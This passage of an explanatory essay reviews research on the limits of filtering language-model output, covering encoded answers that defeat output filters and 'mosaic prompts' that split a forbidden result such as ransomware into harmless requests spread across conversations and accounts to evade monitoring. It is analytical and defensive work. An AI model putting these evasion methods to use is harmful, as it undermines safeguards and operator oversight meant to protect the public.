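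They also proved a limit on filtering answers. In that setting, no filter whose running time is polynomial in the model's own can distinguish the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, because recognising the harm requires solving a puzzle that would take exponentially longer. This seems a poor description of someone seeking instructions for a weapon, who has to be able to read the answer. It better describes outputs that do damage nobody can recognise in advance.

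### Answers in a private code

Even a filter with unlimited computing time may lack information that the user has. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for any filter that passes texts in a set $P$ of permitted texts and replaces all others with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

Glukhov and colleagues first considered texts that are computer programs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted class. They note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical obstacle and is still useful, although malware authors often evade it.

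A second result applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can have the model write its answer in a reversible code that the filter doesn't have. If a text is forbidden, an encoded copy should be forbidden too, since the user can decode it. But for any forbidden text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second. The answer alone doesn't show whether the user has this code, so a consistent filter that checks only the answer must forbid everything or permit everything.

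The argument is valid but sets too strict a standard for a filter. A code that turns one recipe into "The weather is fine" is useless to a user who doesn't already have the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a general method, such as encryption, that the model can carry out correctly. The encoded answer would usually look strange, and the request for it would appear in the prompt. The result doesn't cover input filters, which can block such requests, as Anthropic's input classifier does.

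### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The last problem remains even if a filter judges every text perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues call it a mosaic prompt. A user divides a forbidden result $w$ into parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ that are each permitted, requests them in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards:

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n), \qquad e_i \in P \;\text{ for every } i$$

where $S$ is the plan for combining the parts. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Its individual functions can be harmless, and backup software also encrypts files.

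No single request here is a jailbreak, since the model would answer each one for an honest user. Paraphrasing the requests doesn't help the defender, because they would still ask for harmless functions. A stricter filter would mostly block honest programmers. Suppose an attacker needs 30 parts and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another. All 30 parts would get through on the first try about 74% of the time ($0.99^{30}$), and the attacker could reword any request that was blocked.

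The hard part for the attacker is getting the plan $S$, because anyone who knows which parts to request and how to combine them already has some of the expertise that the filter is meant to withhold. Glukhov and colleagues warn that the model might also supply the plan, but a request for the whole plan is easier to recognise than a request for one part. The danger is therefore probably greater in programming, where a user can run the assembled program to see whether it works, than in fields where testing the result takes a laboratory. The ransomware example shows that a task can be divided this way, but not how much effort the division saves.

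A filter that reads a whole conversation can catch a harmful request split into parts within it, but an attacker can make each part of the request in a new conversation. Glukhov and colleagues describe one strict remedy, limiting the model to inputs and outputs the operator has approved in advance. That might suit a bank's customer service assistant but would make a general chatbot almost useless.

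For other systems, they recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. An operator who links requests from the same account over several weeks may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. The attacker can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single operator sees all the parts.
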